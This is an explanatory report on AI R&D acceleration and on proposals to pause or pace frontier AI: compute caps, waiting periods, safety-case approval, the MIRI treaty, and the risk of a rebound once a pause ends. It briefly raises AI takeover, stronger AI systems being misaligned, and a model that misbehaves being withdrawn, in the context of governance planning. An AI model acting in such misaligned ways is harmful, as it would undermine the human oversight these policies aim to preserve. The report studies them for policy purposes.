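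The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR treats the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

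If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute did not grow faster, so methods had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this range to between two and three because it is uncertain how much AI contributed. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

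In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic explanation: reasoning models may simply have sped up progress at OpenAI first and at Anthropic later. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's progress on a general capability index roughly doubled in speed at about the time it began releasing them, in late 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in speed a year later. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, also attributes an earlier acceleration, found in three of four measures, to reasoning models.

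On this reading, Anthropic adopted one very good method and will not necessarily speed up again. Both explanations can be partly true, since METR thinks that factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025. METR also saw evidence about the more recent months that outsiders cannot examine. AI probably now speeds up research at Anthropic substantially, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and other companies may not see the same speedup.

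Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has helped but gives it less of the credit. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more compute so that they can test more ideas. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

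speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The formula suggests that restricting research compute would still slow progress when AI does much of the labour. A tenfold increase in labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast. Cutting research compute to a tenth brings it back to about 1.3 times the original speed. The effect could be larger in practice, because the AIs doing the research also need chips to run on.

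The danger is that better methods produce AI systems that are better at research, which then find still better methods. Davidson describes this with a number r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of everything that goes into research. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and in his illustrative chart it becomes explosive within five to eight months of full automation. If r is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

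The values in the frozen-compute table make r exactly 1. If AI did all the research, its contribution rose in step with efficiency, and experiments needed no extra chips, methods would keep improving sixfold a year. The gain after five years would be 7,776-fold instead of 30-fold. Experiments do need chips, so the real gain is probably between these figures, but nobody knows where.

### With and without limits on research

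Under a rule that only capped training runs at their present size for three years, as in the earlier example, developers would probably move some of the chips meant for larger runs into research. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, they would be 216 times as efficient after three years, which equals about two years of normal progress at the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier. Developers could use these methods right away in runs under the cap, so capability would keep rising at perhaps half to two-thirds of its usual speed. When the rule ended, the extra chips would supply roughly the remaining year of progress.

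A cap on run size alone is therefore a weak way to gain time, but it may not cause a very large jump. The jump would be larger if the rule stopped companies from training any new frontier models but let them continue their research. They could then apply three years of new methods and three years of new chips all at once, in the first models after the pause. Safety researchers would have spent the whole pause working with old models, and most or all of the delay could disappear soon after it ended.

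AI systems that do research make both of these policies less effective. Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training runs, so limiting the size of training runs would not remove its main cause. A company could keep using its strongest existing model to work on new methods throughout the pause.

Restricting research as well changes the result considerably. With the illustrative values used above, a three-year pause leaves a backlog of methods worth a little under a year if research compute is held at its starting level, and about five and a half months if it is cut to a tenth of that level. With the backlog of chips included, developers would recover about two years in the first case and a year and a half in the second. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a milder restriction. In its example, the share of a company's compute that goes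 to capability research falls from 66% to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, that would slow software progress to 58% of its former speed if labour and total compute stayed the same.

Even then, progress could be unusually fast once the restrictions ended. If a developer came out of the three-year pause with 15.6 times as many chips for experiments and the same number of researchers, software progress would be 3.4 times as fast as before the pause, according to Greenblatt's formula. If AI did all the research and the developer could also run 15.6 times as many AI workers, progress would be at most 15.6 times as fast, because a much larger team rarely gets proportionally more done and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

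## Have other technologies caught up after an interruption?

Nobody seems to have found a technology that returned to its old trend after a ban or war interrupted its progress. This is some evidence against the rebound claim, but few technologies have been interrupted in this way and then resumed progress. The closest test within AI is the American effort to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, who have stayed several months behind the leaders.

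### Looking for a precedent

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 search for historical parallels to a pause in AI. He imagined a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities that is then completely lifted, and looked for anything similar in other technologies. Many technologies depend on one important input, which may keep improving while the technology itself does not. For example, engines might improve while vehicles don't.

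On a graph, an overhang would look like a steady trend, a flat stretch, and then growth fast enough to return to the trend. Heninger also wanted the interruption to have an outside cause, such as a law or a war, and the later growth to come from better inputs. If engineers run out of ideas and then find a new one, the graph may look the same, but we can learn little from that case about the effects of a policy.

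He used two datasets. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological advances has 21 cases, most of which track the best performance achieved to date. Together they gave him several hundred graphs. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. He summarized the results in one word, "No".

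Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many others showed a pause followed by similar or slower growth. Sudden jumps were rare, and they more often followed accelerating growth than a pause.

### The closest cases

The land speed record is the closest example of a technology catching up after an interruption. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses. Meanwhile, engine makers developed the jet engine for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stalled again.

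Heninger notes that people spent little on these records, at most tens of millions of dollars for a car. He suggests that if the record had mattered more, somebody might have used a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother. That reasoning doesn't apply to a ban on AI, because the law would stop developers from using the new chips however eager they were. Once the ban ended, their eagerness would make the rebound faster.

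The graph for optical cables looked most like an overhang. Capacity grew steadily, levelled off, and then jumped back to the old trend. But the cause was technical. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress, as physicists got less and less out of each design and then invented another.

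Some readers thought these were good examples of overhangs, because other ingredients had accumulated before engineers removed the last obstacle. Heninger replied that the resemblance was superficial, since no policy had caused the delay. He is right that the examples are not precedents for a pause, but they do suggest that progress can be fast when several improvements become usable together. This could also happen after a pause that had stopped developers from combining new methods in a large model.

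The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have resumed production at much lower cost. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost figures from before and after the ban, but he found that Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs. This is weak evidence, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, and drinking also depends on incomes, taxes and habits.

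A temporary ban on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, led to lasting rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to all such experiments because of fears about biological hazards. The Asilomar Conference replaced the halt in 1975 with strict guidelines and a ban on certain experiments. Regulators have since relaxed some of these restrictions, but the rules remain stricter than they were before 1974.

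For nuclear power, Heninger looks at what people expect to happen if safety rules are loosened. American reactors became cheaper to build in the 1960s, then much more expensive as the rules tightened. Advocates hope that looser rules would cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect reactors to become a million times cheaper.

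The comparison is biased against the rebound claim. The trend comes from only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and Heninger doubts that it would have continued for so long. The cost of building materials alone would keep reactors from becoming a million times cheaper. One reader argued that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The industry has also lost workers and factories, so this reader expected that if governments relaxed the rules, growth would be slow at first and faster later. Governments haven't relaxed them, so this prediction hasn't been tested.

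### How much the search proves

Most of the several hundred graphs can't show what happens after an outside interruption ends, because most of the technologies never had one that ended. Among the cases Heninger describes in detail, only land speed records and alcohol had such an interruption and then a full return to the earlier freedom. Land speed records caught up partway, and there is no usable data on alcohol's costs. His wider collection presumably includes other interruptions that led to no catch-up, but he doesn't say how many. One reader asked for a summary that gave the number of close comparisons and how many of them matched.

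The overhang objection also doesn't depend on a full return to trend. In the toy model used earlier, a partial rebound could leave safety researchers worse off than no pause.

Another reader proposed a better precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship construction until it lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By this reader's count, the United States built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers during the Second World War. Heninger found figures for total tonnage that seemed to show a rebound for the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. He didn't trust the figures, some of which appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. A naval historian also pointed out that the Americans built so many carriers because they were at war.

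The naval case is therefore poor evidence that unused technology causes a rebound by itself. It does show that a restriction can end in an emergency, when governments suddenly spend far more than they would in peacetime. An AI treaty could also collapse during a conflict, and the increase in spending might then matter more than the stock of chips.

Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible for AI but shouldn't be the default expectation. He thinks progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one, if it resumed at all. His evidence supports not assuming a complete rebound, but it is too limited to rule out a partial one.

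### Would the same things hold AI back?

Heninger suggests three reasons why rebounds are rare, and they fit AI to different degrees.

Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the people who won it are still there when it is due to end, and the industry that opposes it has become poorer. Even policies with a fixed end date often outlive it. In 2013, for example, Congress made most of President Bush's ten-year tax cuts permanent. But Heninger also cites a study of policies that narrowly won state referendums, which found that only about 40% were still in force after a few decades, so a pause on AI might end too. AI companies would also be better able than most banned industries to fight a limit on training, because they could keep selling their existing models while lobbying against it.

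This explanation also does little to answer the overhang objection, which is about what happens if a pause ends. A permanent pause can't cause a rebound, but Bostrom worries that it would permanently deprive people of AI's benefits.

Another reason is that a ban drives away money and talent. New technologies often depend on investors' hopes of profit, and even a temporary ban can destroy those hopes. Investors may return quickly, but people who have changed careers take longer to replace, and students choose other fields.

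This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. AI companies still need investors, mostly to pay for research, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a pause that restricted research would cut that spending, while customers would keep paying for existing models. Few researchers would change careers because of a six-month pause, though many might because of a ten-year one. AI systems can also do more of the research now, and a company can resume using them the day a pause ends.

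The third reason is that a ban reduces demand for the input. Almost no jet engines went into very fast cars, so engines improved whether or not anyone was racing. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and some chips have no other use. If a ban led them to buy fewer, chipmakers would earn less and have less reason to improve their products.

This effect would be weaker while demand for existing models stays as strong as it is now. A commenter on AI Impacts gave another reason to expect AI to be different, which is that its main constraint may be compute, and compute would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In many other technologies, progress is limited by research on the technology itself, so better inputs don't help much. The commenter's argument is only partly right, since recent AI progress has probably depended even more on better methods than on compute.

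### China's distance from the frontier

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers mostly haven't fallen further and further behind, as they should have if a shortage of compute stopped progress. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind.

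The gap then appeared to shrink suddenly. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Fortune (2026) writes that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had fallen from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

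Kimi K3 was stronger at some tasks than others. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In another test, the leading models took full control of a target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. A single figure for the gap can therefore hide large differences between skills, including some of the skills that matter most for safety.

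### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese developers have done more with each chip than their American rivals, though partly by learning from those rivals. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, a developer seven months behind the leaders has about a fifth of their effective compute. If it has a tenth of their chips, it gets roughly twice as much effective compute from each one. This estimate is crude because Chinese companies differ greatly in how much compute they have.

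Scarcity could help by pushing researchers to try risky ideas that save compute. DeepSeek invented several widely admired methods. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.AI, released a model with 750 billion parameters in November 2026 and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large.

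Research needs compute, and Epoch AI doubts that a shortage of it makes developers more inventive overall. It points out that companies with plenty of compute made most of the largest advances, including the first reasoning models. Others can copy an advance quickly once they know it is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using a fraction of the compute.

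Chinese developers can also use the leaders' models directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Epoch AI thinks this can make training several times as efficient, but that this probably isn't enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in chips. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

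Sources disagree about how much Kimi K3 owed to distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts see other explanations too. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot credits its own new designs. As evidence, 佘 notes that Moonshot released a stronger version in October, after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, ranks that version fourth in the world.

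### When access loosened and tightened

Moonshot may not have been short of chips when it trained Kimi K3. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that, according to the US government, the company bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on chips abroad. Chinese companies could legally rent such chips abroad at the time, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). If so, the company that narrowed the gap most sharply had found ways around the restrictions. That fits the idea that a developer held back by compute can advance quickly once it gets more, but we can't tell from one company's success how much was due to the chips and how much to better methods.

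Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power tightened in the autumn of 2026. On 19 November a US rule began requiring licences for large amounts of computing power that foreign data centres supply to them. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas.

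Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American defences against distillation had improved. The new rule could delay the model until 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. These expectations date from the first days of the rule, and black-market chips could weaken its effect. They also combine the effects of two changes, since Chinese developers lost easy access to American chips and to American models' answers at about the same time.

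### Why China is an imperfect guide to a pause

Export limits make it hard for Chinese developers to get chips but leave them free to build the strongest model they can. During a pause, developers would not be allowed to build stronger models, though their supply of chips could grow every year. China's record is therefore better evidence of how well developers cope with scarce compute than of what they would do with a large stock of it.

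Restricting one country also doesn't leave many chips unused. The Business Times reports that after the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell by 7% in less than a month, which made compute cheaper for everyone still allowed to rent it. Under a general pause, no unrestricted rival could use the chips for larger training runs, so many more chips could be available for a rebound.

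In another respect, China's record makes a rebound look faster than it would be after a general pause. While Chinese developers were short of chips, American companies kept finding new methods, showing that they worked, and selling access to the resulting models. After a general pause, nobody would be ahead, so developers would have to make the next advances themselves.

China is a much better guide to what would happen if American companies paused alone. Developers four to eight months behind could soon reach the level where the leaders stopped. They would then have no stronger American models to learn from, so their progress would probably slow as they took the lead.

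## Can a slowdown be designed to keep safety research going and avoid a rebound?

Rules that slow AI can let safety researchers work with the strongest existing models, as most of the 2026 proposals would. Preventing a rebound is harder, because the restrictions that are easiest to adopt let companies keep all their chips, which they could use to undo much of the delay soon after the rules lapsed.

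Leicht complains that nobody yet knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. The proposals range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its research to a worldwide halt that could last decades. They differ in whether safety researchers keep access to capable models, what happens to chips and ideas in the meantime, and how the restriction ends.

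### Amodei's speed limit

The plan in Amodei's September essay has three steps. First, AI companies let in outside evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing. Only the second and third steps could slow progress directly, but the evaluators are needed to verify any promise to slow down.

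In November, Amodei added principles for US legislation. Under them, the government could block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. He calls this "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company may lengthen the wait over time.

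The wait shouldn't hold back safety research, because it applies only to using a new model for research that aims to improve the capabilities of future models. Safety staff can use the new model from the first day. The wait also leaves little room for a rebound, because the company's chips stay busy, its researchers carry on with the previous model, and when the wait ends they gain one model that is a few weeks or months old.

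For the same reasons, a waiting period gains little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent. Anthropic put off a large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this causes a delay of only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

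Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, as they stand, would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

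Amodei rejects stopping, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Earlier in 2026, according to Scientific American, the company suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong about that, the promise to stop matters far more than the waiting period. Westover points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that such promises are hard to believe. A company gives up nothing by promising to stop later, whereas slowing down today shows that it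 is serious.

### Moving chips to customers and safety work

Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project propose restricting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company gives 19% of its compute to customers, 66% to capability work and 4% to other research, including safety. Under the restriction, customers get 51%, capability work 20% and other research 11%. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15% on capability work from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

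To show that it was obeying the cap, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with what data. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability work. An independent auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

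Waiting periods need such checks too. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that a company could obey almost any rule on the chips its auditors can see and break it on others.

The group's August post, by Lifland and colleagues, had set out four options for US regulation. Safety researchers would fare differently under each.

| Option | Example of the rule | Effect on safety research | What could build up |
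|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Stops inside companies unless the rule exempts it | Chips, stored training data, cheaper ways to run models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains a large, protected share | Chips that serve customers |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Could use newer models if exempted | Newer models that capability researchers can't yet use |
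| Risk ceiling | Assessors must put existential risk below 1% a month | Helps a company win permission to advance | Depends on which activities the assessors restrict |

A quarter of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 425,000 H100-equivalents, far more than Chen's single-chip experiments needed. Safety researchers could use that much only by retraining large models or running very large numbers of AI systems as researchers. A minimum share of compute for safety therefore helps most if the dependence claim is true and safety work needs the strongest systems.

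Any rule that favours safety research has to separate it from capability research, and much research is both. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capability work, even if it also makes AI safer. Work on a method like RLHF would therefore have to compete with other capability work under the 15% cap. Lifland and colleagues would instead let companies use their safety compute however they liked, as long as they published the results and nearly all the code. A company that used it to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But the company might then keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety compute share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies misused all of it.

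Safety researchers could also get more compute without slowing capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. When the compute comes from customers, capabilities arrive on their original dates, so there is no slowdown to rebound from. The result depends on how much safety a given amount of compute can buy, which nobody has measured, and on Gan's limit on how long regulators may delay any capability. Still, it suggests that a larger safety budget could provide part of what people want from a slowdown.

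### Could companies switch the chips back overnight?

A company could reassign its chips almost as soon as a cap ended, subject to its contracts with customers. It would have more capable models a few months later, after a training run.

A rough calculation shows how much of the delay would disappear. Suppose a company that spends 66% of its compute on capability work obeys a 15% cap for one year, while its total compute grows as it would have done anyway. When the cap ends, it can put 4.4 times as much compute into capability work. If its training runs grow by the same factor, they bring back

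ln 4.4 / ln 15 = 0.55 years

of normal progress, or 6.6 months, at the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier. The company has also done less research during the year. With the illustrative values used earlier for research on methods, this puts it another 3.3 months behind. It makes up most of that as well, because it returns to full research compute while easier ideas are still waiting to be found. The cap has delayed the company by about ten months on the day it ends, but a year later the company is only 1.2 months behind where it would have been.

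The year would still help safety researchers, who would have more time with models near the present level and, in Dean and Larsen's example, nearly three times the compute. They would keep what they learned, but in the 12 months after the cap, AI would advance about as much as it normally does in 21 months.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that an international agreement could leave "dry tinder" in the form of compute that nobody is using for capability work, and that AI could take off very fast if the agreement dissolved. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, their proposal for an international slowdown, they therefore suggested "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its chips. They consider this less important for a slowdown within one country, which would probably not last long.

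That answer is only partly convincing, since even a one-year cap leaves a backlog of more than six months. The November proposal relies instead on governments using the year to set up a more durable system. Dean and Larsen think a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. If governments set up that system, another restriction replaces the cap, but otherwise most of the delay is soon lost.

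### Limits that rise slowly

Regulators could reduce the jump by lifting the cap in stages. If they raised it steadily from 15% to 66% over two years, the 6.6 months of progress from larger training runs would return gradually over that period. Progress would be a little over a quarter faster than normal, and safety researchers would have time with each new model.

A cap on the share of compute used for capability work already loosens by itself, because 15% of a company's compute becomes a larger amount as the total grows. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, capability work regains its original amount of compute after about 19 months. If it grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, this takes 13 months. Regulators who wanted a longer slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage.

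Westover suggests fixing the amount of compute for capability work, for example at 10% of what a company spent on compute at the end of 2026, or at zero. A fixed limit is stricter because it doesn't loosen as companies grow, but it allows a larger jump when it ends, so it has to be lifted more carefully. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year for two years under the 10% limit, a company returning to its old 66% share could use 41 times as much for capability work, worth about 16 months of normal progress. If capability work were instead capped at 15% of current compute, the factor would be 4.4, however long the cap lasted.

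A deployment lag, such as a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old, sets a limit that rises automatically as newer models reach that age. It delays companies more when AI is improving fast, since a nine-month-old model is then further behind the frontier. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps about as good as lags, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress at once and a lag has more effect in the long run. But if a government suddenly abolished the lag, companies could immediately start using nine months' worth of newer, better models for AI research.

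### Approval for each next step

Carlsmith favours a system in which developers need permission for each new level of capability and get it only by meeting a safety standard. He thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause after which the race resumes. Under his system, the restrictions would still apply at the next level, so developers would never all be free to use a whole backlog at once. Regulators could also relax the standard if projects without approval were catching up.

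Within one country, this could work much like aircraft approval. A company would write a safety case, which is a detailed argument that its next step is safe, and an independent regulator would judge it. The regulator would not need to build any AI, and competing companies would not need to see each other's methods.

Lifland and colleagues thought a well-run risk ceiling was the best of their four options, but that it would need preparation. Unlike a cap on compute, it would reward companies for choosing safer designs or withdrawing a misbehaving model. Their example of a 1% monthly risk is far laxer than the standards in other industries. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

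Westover, writing for the same group in November, argues against relying on safety cases now because nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to use their judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue as before with official approval. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, since even a driver who knows where the edge is can misjudge the brakes.

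To prevent a rebound, approval also has to cover research. A company waiting for permission to use a model can keep finding better methods, and its next model may be much stronger than the one regulators were considering. Regulators could approve only small steps, such as a doubling of effective compute, but they would need to know how good the company's methods were. Evaluators inside the company could tell them, but that information would be much harder to get from a company in another country.

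### The MIRI treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose the most restrictive of these systems in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less compute than several openly available models were trained with. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

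Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would take about 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored group could therefore run modest experiments but not come near the frontier.

The treaty also restricts research on algorithms, since better methods would weaken its thresholds. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. They also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed sevenfold. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of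 people have the necessary skills.

Under a halt, safety researchers could still use existing models, and many experiments on small models would fall far below the thresholds. For example, retraining a model of 14 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. But researchers would get no stronger models to study, and they could not train a new frontier model by a different method to see whether it behaved better. Alignment research that also improved general AI systems might be illegal.

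Scher and colleagues accept these losses partly because they don't trust the main alternative, having AI systems do the alignment research. Early systems may not be able to solve the alignment problem, and stronger ones may be misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent so that those people could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade. He wants any slowdown to allow research on real AI systems, including research by AI, because he doubts governments could keep up a ban for decades.

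The restrictions on research would prevent most of the backlog of methods, but chips could still accumulate. If the supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years while methods stood still, the extra chips would be worth about 3.4 years of normal progress. The figure would probably be much lower, since companies would have less reason to buy chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as long as chips exist, a country could break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to make the treaty more acceptable and to let people keep using today's AI.

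The treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests that governments lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success in solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the development. An orderly end like this would leave little opportunity for a race. A rebound would be most likely if the treaty collapsed, for instance because one government suspected another of running a secret project.

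### Shared secrets and concentrated power

Carlsmith thinks step-by-step approval becomes much harder between rival states. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international body might have to see how its developers made it. If some of the body's staff came from China or secretly worked for it, the United States would expect the developers' methods to leak, perhaps into a hidden Chinese project, and would in effect be giving away its lead in algorithms. Governments could avoid this by banning all further steps, as the MIRI treaty does at first, but then nobody could approve any. Carlsmith hopes AI systems might one day check a safety case without revealing its contents.

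Carlsmith is even more worried about concentrated power. Within a country, the regulator that approves AI can be separate from the companies that build it, but there is no neutral international authority. Governments might therefore merge their work into a single project, or one country might use military superiority to impose the rules on everyone else. Whoever controlled that project or country would have enormous power. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms much more frightening than monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues reply that power is already on course to become concentrated, because a handful of people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence.

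Carlsmith thinks rivals could both keep to a slowdown. In his example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country does better to hold back too. Each side therefore needs good evidence that the other has slowed down, which makes monitoring more valuable.

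### Reasons to keep the chips

A country that slows down alone may want to be able to rebound. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, and they would let American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. On this view, the unused chips that could bring on a dangerous jump also make slowing down strategically safer, because the United States could use them to speed up again. Destroying them or limiting their production makes sense only if China accepts similar limits.

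The compute plans partly support Thompson's suspicion that a slowdown would suit the labs commercially, though he believes their concern about safety is sincere. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers receive 2.7 times as much compute as before, at a time when companies can't meet demand. A rule that binds every frontier developer also lets each of them spend less on the race without falling behind.

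A rule that companies profit from can still be a good one, and they have less reason to evade it. But Thompson's argument is a good reason to look closely at which restrictions the companies support. Publishing safety research or accepting a nine-month lag would cost them much more than a 14-day wait.

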